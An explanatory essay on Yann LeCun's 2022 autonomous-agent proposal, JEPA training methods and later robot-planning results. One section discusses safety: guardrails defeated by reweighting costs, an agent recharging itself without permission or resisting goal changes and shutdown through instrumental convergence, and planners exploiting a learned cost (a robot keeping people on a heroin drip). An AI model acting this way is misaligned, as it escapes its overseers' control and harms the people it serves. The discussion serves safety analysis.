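# Yann LeCun's 2022 "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" and its bet against large language models

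## The 2022 paper and the agent it proposed

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) is a position paper by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun sketches a machine that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, then use what it had learned to plan its actions. He offers the design as a route to machines that learn as animals and humans do, and argues that two more popular routes fall short. One is to keep enlarging large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward.

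The design centres on the world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. LeCun explains its use with driving. An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while a self-driving system that relies on reinforcement learning may need thousands of trials to find out that taking a bend too fast ends in a skid. The adolescent already knows enough about how heavy objects move to foresee the skid without having to try it.

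The full paper, version 0.9.2, is dated 27 June 2022. LeCun posted it on OpenReview, a website where researchers comment on one another's work. He had outlined the proposal four months earlier in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). In September he told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that he considered the paper a working document and would revise it after receiving comments. He has since moved to Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions*.

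LeCun attributes almost all of the paper's ideas to earlier authors, claims priority for none of them, and describes his own part as assembling them into a consistent whole. He gives no date by which the machine should exist and no test it should pass, saying only that the work will probably take many years. The paper is therefore a bet against language models only in a figurative sense, since he named no stake and no outcome that would settle it.

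LeCun sets AI research three problems. First, machines must learn, largely by observation, to represent the world, predict it and act in it, because trials in the real world are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Second, they must reason and plan in a way that fits gradient-based learning, the method behind deep learning, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Logical symbols can't be changed by small amounts, so symbolic reasoning is hard to combine with this method. Third, machines must represent what they perceive and what they plan at several levels of detail and over several time scales. For example, someone planning a journey to another city decides to take a train long before thinking about how to open its doors.

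### Six modules

The agent has six modules. All are differentiable, so the agent can compute gradients through the whole system, from a bad predicted outcome back to the action that would cause it.

The perception module first turns signals from the sensors into a representation, a vector of numbers that stands for the current state of the world and ideally keeps only what matters for the task. The world model then fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what happens next, including what would happen under actions the agent has not taken. LeCun considers the world model the most complex module and thinks that designing and training it is arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. For this module he proposes JEPA, a network that predicts representations instead of raw data, and a stacked version called H-JEPA.

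A cost module gives every state, real or predicted, a single number called its energy, which LeCun likens to discomfort. The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. A short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states along with their costs. The configurator adjusts the other five modules for the task at hand.

The agent needs a configurator because LeCun gives it only one world model. He hypothesises that humans and animals also have a single world model, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and reconfigure it for each situation. Sharing one model across tasks saves hardware and lets the agent use knowledge from one task in another. But the agent can think through only one demanding task at a time, and LeCun suggests that people may be limited to one conscious line of reasoning for the same reason.

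### Reacting and planning

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun calls Mode-1 and Mode-2 after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2".

Mode-1 is a direct reaction. The perception module encodes an observation x as a state, s[0] = Enc(x), and a policy module, a network that maps states to actions, outputs a[0] = A(s[0]). The agent uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose the action. This is quick but hard to improve by experience alone, because actions affect the cost through the real world, and the agent can't compute a gradient through that. It would have to try many slightly different actions and compare the results. Some standard reinforcement learning methods do this, but LeCun objects that it is slow and potentially dangerous.

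In Mode-2, the agent tests actions in its world model before taking them in the world. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts each resulting state in turn, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and the cycle repeats until it finds a plan with a low total. The agent carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes again and makes a new plan, so that prediction errors do not accumulate.

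Engineers have used this procedure, model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost, whereas a classical control engineer would write both by hand. If the predicted cost varies smoothly with the actions, the actor can use gradients to work out which way to change them. If the choices are discrete, such as left or right at a fork, the actor has to use search methods like those in chess and Go programs.

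Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so LeCun has the agent turn repeated plans into habits. The agent first plans a good sequence of actions in Mode-2. Training then adjusts the policy module to reduce D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])), a measure of the distance between the planned action ǎ[t] and the policy module's own action A(s[t]). After enough training, the policy module gives roughly the planned action in a single pass, without planning. Several such policies can run at once, each for its own task, and a policy can also supply the first guess for a new round of planning.

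### The cost, and what it decides

What the planner aims at depends entirely on the cost module. Its output is the sum of two parts, each of them a weighted sum of smaller costs:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overheating, excessive force on the limbs and a low battery. He also suggests drives to stand up, explore, and seek human company and praise, along with an aversion to human pain. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) still listed drives among the things that animals and humans have and machine learning lacks.

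TC, the critic, is the trainable part and predicts future intrinsic cost. The short-term memory stores triplets of a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state s_τ and the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error ‖IC(s_τ+δ) − TC(s_τ)‖². The stored states may be ones the agent only simulated while planning. With a good critic, the agent doesn't have to simulate every plan to the end, because the critic can estimate the cost of what follows from a state partway through.

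The agent's choices depend heavily on the weights. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and its goal is position 2. It takes two steps, each of −1, 0 or 1, and the cost after each step is (s − 2)², where s is its position. Moving right twice gives costs of 1 and 0, a total of 1. Staying put gives a cost of 4 twice, a total of 8, so the agent moves right.

Suppose there is now a hot plate at position 1, and touching it adds a cost. If the plate adds 5, crossing has a total cost of 6 and staying has a cost of 8, so the agent crosses. If the plate adds 10, the total for crossing rises to 11, so the agent stays where it is. In both cases, every other sequence has a higher cost than the better of these two. The agent's choice changes when the penalty passes 7, although nobody programmed it to cross or to stay.

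LeCun sees an advantage in this because an objective is easier to design than a complete behaviour, and an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. But the example also shows a drawback, since changing a weight or the planning horizon can make the agent cross the plate. If the plate's cost stays at 10 and the weight on reaching the goal doubles, crossing costs 12 and staying costs 16, so the agent crosses. It also crosses if both weights stay the same but it plans three steps ahead instead of two, because staying then costs 12 and crossing still costs 11. A critic can have the same effect as the longer plan, because it adds the predicted future cost of remaining far from the goal.

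### Can anyone write a safe intrinsic cost?

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, unchanged by learning or outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Yet the configurator can change this cost by setting the weights u₁ to uₖ on its terms. LeCun acknowledges that complex changes to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails", and therefore suggests that the configurator only reweight a fixed set of terms.

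The hot plate example shows that reweighting alone can defeat a guardrail. Holding the guardrail's own weight constant would not prevent this, because raising the weight on another term has the same effect. A strict rule against any plan that touches the plate would hold, but LeCun's equations contain only costs that are added together. The intrinsic cost also depends on a representation from the perception module, which keeps learning. If that representation changes, the cost may end up measuring something else even though its formula is frozen.

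Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of brain-like AI, goes further in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that because the agent plans to lower its intrinsic cost over the long run, anything the cost leaves out matters to it only as a means to that end. Staying switched on, holding resources and stopping others from changing its goals would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to pursue them. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

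Byrnes uses hunger, the plainest of the proposed drives, as an example. Suppose the hunger term depends on the battery level, and the world model predicts that people might not recharge the robot. Plans that let the robot recharge itself without permission will then score better than plans in which it has to ask. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Byrnes thinks deleting these terms would not help much, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same kind of incentive.

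So the terms for human joy and human pain would have to restrain the other terms, and no programmer can write human joy as a formula. LeCun doesn't explain how to build these terms, so Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames and engineers would train a network on the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Such a network is reliable only on inputs similar to its training examples. A planner searches for states of unusually low cost, and the network will misjudge some of them. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot edits films until an odd texture earns a top score. In another, it keeps people on a heroin drip and they keep thanking it. The critic can fail in the same way when it judges plans unlike anything in the agent's memory.

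Byrnes concludes that nobody can yet write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect good behaviour from an agent capable of work such as human-level research. He treats this as an open problem and points out that some mechanism in human brains produces kindness, but nobody knows how it works. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his post, proposes changes to the architecture that might answer his objection.

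LeCun's answer in the paper is that the drives are hard-wired. Engineers choose them, training cannot erode them, and some of the terms are guardrails. Elsewhere he has argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe as they did turbojets and cars, by continually refining it. The argument about dominance seems to miss Byrnes's point, which requires only a planner and a battery, not a wish to dominate. The comparison with turbojets is more convincing. An agent with a poor world model will not find the exotic plans that worry Byrnes, and engineers could learn a good deal from weak agents before they build strong ones. How much that helps depends on whether weak agents fail in similar ways to strong ones, which neither side has settled.

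Ivan Vendrov, in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, objects that LeCun specifies neither the guardrail terms nor how the configurator would learn to adjust them. Vendrov also expects safety to depend on how the modules interact, which designers cannot work out beforehand. Much would then depend on testing and on how much power the people who deploy the agent give it, how carefully they check its plans and how long they let it plan. The three-step version of the hot plate example shows why planning time matters.

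But Vendrov also sees an advantage in the design. The agent plans explicitly, using a model that only makes predictions, so an overseer who could read the predicted states could check them for a catastrophe before the agent acted. This advantage lasts only if each module still performs only its intended function as training proceeds, and Vendrov concedes that the world model or the configurator might learn its own policies.

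### First reception

Before the final draft was out, MIT Technology Review's *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI* (24 June 2022) reported on a draft that LeCun had shared with the magazine, and called it "far from comprehensive". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute welcomed a new approach from within deep learning, but thought it unlikely to produce human-level intelligence soon. Natasha Jaques, then at Google Brain, found it odd that language was missing. She said a person can learn not to touch a hot pan by being told, and asked how anyone would update LeCun's world model without words. Her question is fair for the hot plate too, because the paper does not work out how a warning would reach the agent's predictions.

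Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called it a weird omission that LeCun had not discussed how people would control the agent's behaviour and motivations, or which people would do so. The first criticism is a little harsh, because the cost module is LeCun's account of control, though a thin one. But he doesn't say who would choose the agent's drives.

A quarrel over credit began at the same time. Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-director of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Switzerland, commented on OpenReview that the paper repeated work he had published from 1990 onwards. LeCun told ZDNET that this was "flag-planting", and that having an idea is very different from making it work on a real problem. Schmidhuber replied that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it. He added that LeCun himself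 had listed "main original contributions" in the paper.

The paper partly supports both men. LeCun disclaims priority on the first page and again under related work, and Meta AI had already described the February outline as a regrouping of existing ideas. But he also lists four contributions that are "perhaps" original: the fully differentiable architecture, H-JEPA, a family of training methods, and the use of H-JEPA for planning under uncertainty. He credits other people's work from the early 1990s on neural networks that learn models for control, but cites only two of Schmidhuber's papers, both written with David Ha in 2018. He omits Schmidhuber's earlier work, including *On Learning to Think* (2015), which concerns controllers that use learned world models.

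LeCun does not claim to have invented world models or planning in general, so the dispute over those is about citation, but the dispute over JEPA is about substance. Schmidhuber later argued that JEPA is essentially a method he had published in 1992. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces LeCun's reply, a joke that he had invented everything because he had once written f(x) = 0 in high school. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* (2022), matching LeCun's criticisms of deep learning with passages from a 2018 paper of his own that LeCun had dismissed as "mostly wrong".

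### What LeCun left open

LeCun acknowledges that he does not know whether anyone can build an H-JEPA and train it from video. He calls the workings of the short-term memory "somewhat fuzzy". Gradient-based planning may be very difficult in practice, and he does not prescribe a particular substitute. Uncertainty makes planning harder. If each step has k possible outcomes, a plan of t steps has kᵗ possible futures, so ten outcomes per step over ten steps give ten billion. The agent would have to discard nearly all of them unexamined, and LeCun points to existing search methods without saying how they would fit into the design.

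LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the agent. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals and set up the agent for each one, but he leaves open how it could learn to do so. In the hot-plate example, a person chose the goal, wrote it as (s − 2)² and set the penalty for touching the plate. In the full design, engineers would still specify the intrinsic drives, but the configurator would have to turn "get to the other side" into a cost function by itself and decide how heavily to weigh it against being burned.

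## How JEPA learns by predicting representations

LeCun wants the agent to build its world model mainly through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict one part of the data from another, so nobody has to label the data. For example, the network might receive the first few seconds of a video, x, and learn to predict the next few seconds, y. This is difficult because many different continuations fit the same beginning.

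A generative model, in LeCun's usage, predicts y itself, which for video means every pixel of every future frame. LeCun considers this essentially impossible over long periods. Nobody can predict the exact texture of a carpet or the position of every leaf on a tree in the wind, and a model that has to try uses enormous resources on details that rarely matter for planning. Text is easier because a model can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary, but not to every possible video frame.

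JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture, encodes both x and y and predicts only the representation of y. If the encoder drops a detail, such as the positions of leaves in a video, the predictor doesn't have to predict it. A JEPA cannot easily generate the video itself, but this matters little for planning because the cost module evaluates predicted states rather than images.

### Energy and the fork in the road

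A JEPA has two encoders, which compute s_x = Enc_x(x) and s_y = Enc_y(y), and a predictor, which estimates s_y from s_x. The predictor also takes a latent variable z, an unobserved quantity that stands for whatever x does not reveal about y. The prediction error is the energy:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

F(x, y) = the lowest value of E(x, y, z) over all allowed z

D is a measure of distance, such as the squared error. F is low if y is a plausible continuation of x and high if it is not. LeCun also uses "energy" for the agent's discomfort, but here it measures only how badly x and y fit together.

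His example is a car approaching a fork in the road. Suppose s_y contains only the car's position a few seconds later, and the predictor outputs (−1, 2) when z is "left" and (1, 2) when z is "right". A camera then records the car at (−0.9, 2). The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 for left and 1.9² = 3.61 for right, so z is set to "left" and the energy of the pair is 0.01.

Without z, the predictor has to make the same prediction for both branches. If half the cars in the training videos go to (−1, 2) and half to (1, 2), a prediction of (p, 2) has an average squared error of ½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1, which is lowest at p = 0. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards (0, 2), between the branches, where no car goes. For the car at (−0.9, 2), the squared error is 0.81. A pixel model that averages like this produces a blur, and LeCun notes that early video predictors without latent variables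 produced blurry predictions.

The agent can work out z only after it has seen y. While it is planning, it hasn't reached the fork yet, so it has to consider both values of z, which is why the number of possible futures grows so fast.

### Collapse

Training a JEPA changes the target as well as the prediction, which allows a useless solution called collapse. If both encoders output the same constant for every input, the predictor only has to output that constant too. The energy is then zero for every x and y, even when they are incompatible. A model that predicts pixels without a latent variable cannot collapse, because its target is the video, which training cannot change.

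The latent variable can cause collapse too. Suppose z could be any point on the map instead of only "left" or "right". The predictor could then ignore s_x and output z. Setting z to (−0.9, 2) would give zero error for the car on the left branch, but another z would do the same for a car in the middle of a lake. With only two values of z, only two positions have zero energy, and the point (0, 2) between them has an energy of 1.

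LeCun therefore sets four criteria for training. The representation s_x should carry as much information as possible about x, and s_y as much as possible about y. s_y should be easy to predict from s_x. Finally, z should carry as little information as possible, which might be done by making it discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy. LeCun does not know which of these will work best.

Contrastive training, a popular way to prevent collapse, lowers the energy of true pairs and raises the energy of mismatched ones, such as the start of one video and the end of another. LeCun objects that the energy rises only where there are mismatched examples, and that the number of examples needed may grow exponentially with the dimension of the representation. He prefers regularised training, which needs only true pairs and adds a penalty that limits how much of the space can have low energy.

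His main example is VICReg, a method that Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, first applied to pairs of distorted copies of the same image. Besides the distance between the two representations, the loss contains a variance term and a covariance term, both computed over a batch of images. For each component of the representation, the variance term is

max(0, 1 − √(Var + 0.0001))

A component that is the same for every image incurs a penalty of 0.99, while one with a standard deviation of at least 1 incurs none. A network could still satisfy this term by writing the same varying number into every component. The covariance term prevents that by penalizing the sum of the squared covariances between each pair of different components. In a representation with two components, each with a variance of 1, this penalty is 1 if they are exact copies and zero if they are uncorrelated.

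### The slow copy and the return to a regulariser

Meta's best-known JEPA models for images and video mostly used another method. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues hide patches of a video and train a network to predict the representations of the hidden parts. In slightly simplified notation, they minimise

‖Pred(Δ, Enc(x)) − sg(Enc′(y))‖₁

Here x is the video with patches missing, y is the full video and Δ marks where the missing patches were. Enc′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each training step, its weights θ′ become mθ′ + (1 − m)θ, where θ are the encoder's current weights and m is slightly below 1. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the target fixed when gradients are computed, so training cannot reduce the error by directly moving the target towards the prediction.

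This usually prevents collapse, but the formula does not rule it out, since a constant encoder would still have zero loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that the theory behind the method is limited because the method does not, in general, minimise a well-defined objective. They also describe training with VICReg as unstable, and an earlier world model based on it needed a seven-term loss.

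In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the search for anti-collapse tricks to Whac-A-Mole and go back to using a single regulariser, which they call SIGReg. It pushes the representations in a batch towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this distribution minimises the worst-case error when nobody knows in advance which tasks the representations will be used for.

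Testing a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg tests it one direction at a time. It picks a random direction and projects every representation onto it, which gives one number h per input. Then, at several values of t, it compares the batch average of e^(ith) with e^(−t²/2), the value for a standard Gaussian. If a collapsed encoder outputs zero for every input, the average is 1 at every t, and the mismatch produces a large penalty. SIGReg averages the result over many directions, typically about a thousand, and draws new ones at each training step. If the projections matched a Gaussian in every direction, the whole distribution would have to be Gaussian.

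The full loss is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg, so engineers have one weight to tune. They don't need a stop-gradient or a slow copy, and for images they don't need a predictor either. VICReg is roughly a weaker version of the same idea that checks only means, variances and covariances. Points arranged in an X can pass those checks even though the size of one coordinate determines the size of the other.

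In practice the guarantee is weaker than in theory. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 representations with 64 dimensions, confined them to a smaller subspace and adjusted them to score as well as possible on SIGReg. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed as Gaussian, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Testing more directions did not help, but larger batches did. They also argue that the Gaussian target is wrong, because the prediction term favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images, whereas length and direction are independent in a Gaussian. On ImageNet-100, a standard image-recognition test, accuracy rose from 78.9% with SIGReg to 81.0% with a regulariser that drops this independence. This modest gain suggests that partial collapse makes the representation less efficient but not useless.

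Engineers still use some of the older methods. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, combines SIGReg with a stop-gradient and a frozen pretrained encoder in a driving model.

All these models follow LeCun's case against predicting pixels, but they lack the latent variable z, his main device for representing several futures. In V-JEPA 2, Δ gives the positions of the missing patches but no information about their contents. LeWorldModel's predictor receives the agent's actions, so if the agent is driving the car at the fork, those actions determine which branch it takes. If someone else is driving, the predictor has to compromise between the branches, or the encoder has to leave out which branch the car took.

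### Planning at several levels

In H-JEPA, LeCun's stack of JEPAs, the lower JEPA predicts a short way ahead in detail. The upper one encodes the lower one's representation again, s2[0] = Enc2(s[0]), and predicts further ahead in less detail. Drivers can similarly predict their car's path over the next few seconds from how they use the wheel and pedals. Over a longer trip, traffic lights and other cars make the exact path unpredictable, but drivers can still estimate when they will arrive.

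Planning in H-JEPA starts at the top level. LeCun's example is commuting to work, which the top level might divide into driving to the station and catching a train. Muscles can't carry out "drive to the station" directly, so H-JEPA treats a high-level action like this as a condition that the level below must satisfy, in this case being at the station. A cost C(s[2]) measures how far the lower level's predicted state s[2] is from meeting the condition, and the lower level searches for actions a[0] and a[1] that reduce this cost. Driving to the station requires leaving the house, which requires standing up and walking to the door. This continues down to muscle commands, which the agent can choose only when it sees what obstacles are in the way.

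A strictly top-down plan can fail if the top level sets a condition that the lower level cannot meet, for example because the car will not start. LeCun recommends optimising the levels jointly but gives no algorithm for it. He does specify which network feeds which, and how a high-level action becomes a cost for the level below. He only sketches how the agent would learn high-level actions such as "drive to the station", which do not appear in a robot's log of motor commands.

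Four years later, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), again with LeCun as a co-author, supplied a way to do this. During training, another encoder compresses the low-level actions between two high-level states into a single high-level action. During planning, the top level searches over these compressed actions, and the state it predicts becomes the subgoal. The lower level then looks for actions whose predicted result, once encoded by Enc2, is close to that subgoal. The condition is therefore a predicted state, no longer the high-level action. Each level moves in steps of fixed length, whereas the stages of a commute vary. Zhang and colleagues leave variable steps to future work.

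### When the background is easier to predict

JEPA training keeps predictable information, which may not be the information a task needs. Sobal and colleagues (2022), including LeCun, demonstrated this problem in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, a few months after LeCun's paper. They made short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background, trained several kinds of model on them, and tested whether a linear layer could read the dot's position from each model's representation. When the noise changed in every frame, the JEPAs did at least as well as a model that reconstructed pixels. When the noise stayed fixed throughout each video, the JEPAs failed, while the pixel model still worked at all but the highest noise levels.

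The VICReg loss allows this to happen. Suppose the encoder copies the background noise and ignores the dot. The noise is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero. It differs between videos, so each component varies enough to satisfy the variance term. Its components are independent, so the covariance term is zero too. The total loss is then minimal, even though the representation contains nothing about the dot. LeCun wants representations to contain as much information as possible, but VICReg only measures how spread out they are, and copying the noise makes them very spread out. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashcam videos might similarly learn cloud patterns instead of traffic.

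Their experiment used a toy world, but Zhang and colleagues found the same failure with real robots. They trained on DROID, a collection of videos of people remotely operating robot arms in many different settings. The room stays the same throughout a video while the arm moves, so training on prediction and SIGReg alone produced representations that kept information about the room and lost information about the arm. The resulting plans were about as far from the human operator's path as leaving the arm still. SIGReg could not prevent this because the videos show many different rooms, so representations of the room alone can be well spread out. Sobal and colleagues had hoped that a hierarchy would help, but the upper levels of an H-JEPA receive only the information that the first level has kept.

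LeCun anticipated part of the problem. He writes that the architecture of the encoders and predictor implicitly determines what a JEPA represents. He proposes adding prediction heads, small networks trained to predict quantities that are easy to derive from the data and known to matter for the task. Zhang and colleagues added a similar head, which takes two consecutive states and predicts the action between them. This forces the encoder to keep track of the arm, and planning worked with the head in place. *MotionJEPA* (2026) instead adds a regulariser based on the differences between frames.

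With this remedy, someone has to decide in advance what matters, because prediction alone does not pick it out. This is a small problem when the extra target is readily available, as with a robot that records its own actions. It is a bigger problem for ordinary internet video, which has no such record and which LeCun wanted to be a main source of knowledge about the world. An action head also favours information about what the agent controls. When Sobal and colleagues trained an encoder on action prediction alone, it did very well with one dot but failed with three, where the agent's own movement was only part of what the encoder needed to capture. A driving agent has the same difficulty with pedestrians, because its record of steering and braking does not include their movements.

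## What JEPA models have achieved on video and robots

Meta's first JEPA models learned only to turn images and video into useful representations. They did not model actions, so they could be trained on recordings alone.

I-JEPA (2023) worked on single images. Given one block of an image, it predicted the representations of several other blocks from their positions. Meta trained one of its larger versions on 16 GPUs in under 72 hours, and it did well at image recognition without the artificially distorted copies that VICReg relies on. V-JEPA (2024) extended the method to video by hiding patches that run through many frames. Assran and colleagues later tested it on Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people handling objects, in which many of the 174 actions differ only in how things move. V-JEPA reached 74.3% accuracy. They list 56.1% for VideoMAEv2, a larger model that learned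 by reconstructing pixels.

### Intuitive physics

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA had also learned how objects behave. They adapted a method from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. The model receives two similar videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. As each video plays, the model predicts the representation of the upcoming frames. It passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video.

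V-JEPA judged 98% of the pairs correctly in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAEv2 and two language models that accept video, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, scored close to chance. V-JEPA did well on tests in which objects vanished but badly on those involving collisions. Even a version trained on one week of video scored above chance.

The 98% score seems to have depended on simple scenes. Four months later Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2, a similar test with more complex synthetic environments. Most models scored about 50%, while people were nearly always right.

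Maes and colleagues ran a similar test on LeWorldModel in three simulated environments. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. They interpret this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. That interpretation is generous, because real objects don't suddenly change colour by themselves either.

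### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

With V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, Meta tried to build a model that could learn from video and use what it learned to act. Meta first trained an encoder of about 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video and a million still images. The encoder scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2. On a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do one second later, its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. The previous best was 27.6%, from a system built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

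Training on 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only 1.0 point. A model three times as large added 1.5 points, longer training added 0.8, and longer, higher-resolution clips added 0.7, bringing the average to 88.2%. These tests may have little room left for improvement, since the larger model gained 5.3 points on the kitchen test.

To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of remotely operated robot arms from the DROID dataset. The predictor takes the representation of the current frame, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the representation of the next frame. The team did not use information about which task the arm was performing or whether the attempt succeeded.

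A person then gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The planner samples many possible actions and predicts the result of each. It scores each action by the distance between the predicted representation and that of the photograph, then samples new actions near the best ones. After several rounds, the arm carries out one action, a movement of at most about 13 cm, and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

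Assran and colleagues at Meta tested this on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates human operators. Octo's developers had trained it on over a million robot recordings, and Assran's team trained it further on all of DROID. The success rates below are averages over the two labs.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
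|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is a good result for an arm in an unfamiliar lab, but the individual figures are imprecise. Sixteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 58% to 92%. Oddly, the arm succeeded at placing the box far more often than at grasping it in the separate grasping test.

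The second comparison was with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which the team also trained further on DROID. Planning each action on one GPU took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. For a pick-and-place run of 18 actions, that adds up to over an hour of planning with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos reached the target in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC in that lab, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place.

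V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times faster than Cosmos per candidate action, since it evaluated 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds while Cosmos evaluated 800 in 4 minutes. The difference in success is harder to interpret because V-JEPA 2-AC searched ten times as many candidates. Cosmos had the advantages of 7 billion parameters and training on 20 million hours of video, but Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so they had no established method to follow.

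Much of the 2022 design is missing from this robot. For pick-and-place, people supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The robot switched to the second photograph after 4 actions and to the third after 10 more, on a fixed schedule. In LeCun's design, the configurator and the upper levels of H-JEPA would find such subgoals themselves. The robot also has no intrinsic cost or critic, and its planner only minimizes the distance to a picture. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead, so it moved greedily towards the next photograph. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

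V-JEPA 2-AC has no latent variable, so it makes one prediction for each action even when the outcome is uncertain. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate proposal despite the similar name, describes existing JEPA world models as generally deterministic and introduces a model that predicts a probability distribution over future representations.

### Planning further ahead

Without the intermediate photographs, the planner would have to rely on the distance to the final photograph, which can be a poor guide. An agent on the other side of a wall from its goal may be close to the goal in the representation but still have a long way to walk.

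Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, write in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) that the ability of JEPA models to support planning "remains limited". They tested a standard JEPA in a simulated room divided by a wall with one door. It succeeded in 55% of trials when its training data contained small steps and 89% when the steps were larger. In small mazes, it succeeded in 54%. They then trained an encoder so that the distance between two representations reflects how many steps separate the two states, which is close to what LeCun wanted from the critic. The best version raised the three success rates to 71%, 96% and 63%, respectively.

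Maes and colleagues built LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters. One GPU can train the whole model in a few hours. It represents each image as a single token, a vector of 192 numbers, and so uses about 200 times fewer tokens than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. As a result, it plans up to 48 times faster, in under a second.

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM on four simulated tasks. LeWorldModel did better at pushing a T-shaped block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in 3D. In the simplest task, walking between two rooms, it did worse than both DINO-WM and an earlier JEPA trained from scratch. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg, which spreads representations over many dimensions, is poorly suited to an environment with so few. They also say that planning still works only over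 short horizons.

The best result I know of on longer plans comes from a small simulated test. Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on 50 tasks in each of four environments, with a fixed camera and background. In the hardest environment, a four-legged "ant" has to cross a maze. LeWorldModel, which plans on a single level, succeeded in 18% of the maze tasks, while a three-level H-JEPA succeeded in 73% and used less computation.

 

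The gain came from both the upper levels' representations and the intermediate subgoals. When Zhang and colleagues kept the three levels but gave them all the same representation, the ant succeeded only about half as often. When they instead planned on the bottom level alone and measured the distance to the goal at the top level, it succeeded in 22% of the tasks. The upper levels lose information about the ant's legs but keep its position, and their distances rise smoothly along the corridors, so they guide the planner toward the goal better. The subgoals break the route into short stretches.

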